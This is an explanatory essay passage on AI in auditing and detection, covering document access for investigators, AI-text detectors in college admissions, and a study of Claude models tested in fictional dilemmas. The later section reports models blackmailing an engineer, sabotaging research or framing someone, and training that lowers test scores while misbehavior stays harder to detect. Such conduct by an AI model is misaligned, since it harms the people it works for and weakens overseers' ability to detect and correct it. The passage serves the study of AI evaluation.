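AI can help investigators examine powerful targets only if they can get the documents and have the staff to act on them. A benefit claimant usually has to hand over records to be paid, while a large company can dispute a request for records in court. The IRS has used AI to pick large partnerships for audit, without clear results so far, and most governments and companies don't answer satellite alerts about methane leaks. I think AI removes an obstacle to examining powerful targets by making documents less expensive to read, but access and follow-up will often matter more.

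Software can also be more consistent than people. Isley and colleagues asked admissions officers to guess which essays AI had written. GPTZero flagged 67.8% of the essays the officers thought were probably AI-written. The officers gave lower ratings to essays they suspected, even after the researchers accounted for the essays' quality and whether GPTZero had flagged them. In real admissions, each AI-written essay was associated with a 1.5-point lower chance of acceptance, although the program ran no detector and made no formal accusations that applicants could contest.

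A detector with a fixed threshold would at least leave a record. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago research brief, describes how an institution can set its threshold by how many false accusations it will tolerate. But consistency also makes a bad detector worse. One that Park and colleagues tested wrongly flagged every manuscript.

### When the AI model is the one being checked

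Developers also test AI models for bad behavior and train them to behave better. If the training covers only what the tests measure, a model might improve on the tests but not elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Their tests put a model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

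Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI did the right thing, which lowered the rate only to 15%. Training on examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%. But training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without removing much of it.

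They then tried training data that looked very different from the test. It consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. This produced the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model also did better in the broader audit. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs that behave well. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the documents and stories weren't written to resemble the test.

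A model trained on a test resembles the Ecuadorian companies that matched the tax agency's revenue figure in one respect: it can do well on the measure while the problem remains. Developers therefore need checks that were not used in training.

The causes differ, though. The companies chose what to report, whereas nothing in the experiments suggests that the AI was hiding anything, and its original training data predated the publication of the test scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues mostly blame gaps in the earlier safety training, which consisted largely of ordinary chats and rarely showed a model using tools to act on its own. Training on one kind of dilemma taught the AI too little about the others. The multitask model, in which effort on one task comes at the expense of another, does not explain the result.

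Training also changes the model itself, while an audit mostly changes what a taxpayer expects to gain or lose. A tax agency can't make a plumber more honest about cash income by teaching him to give good advice, but a similar approach worked for Claude. Developers can test the same model in thousands of new situations at little cost, so they can run far more unannounced checks than a tax agency can.

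Those checks still cover only the situations someone thought to include. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's small and mid-sized models, and they say they can't rule out harmful behavior that their tests don't detect. If developers keep using the same separate audits to choose training methods, they could gradually end up optimizing for those audits too.
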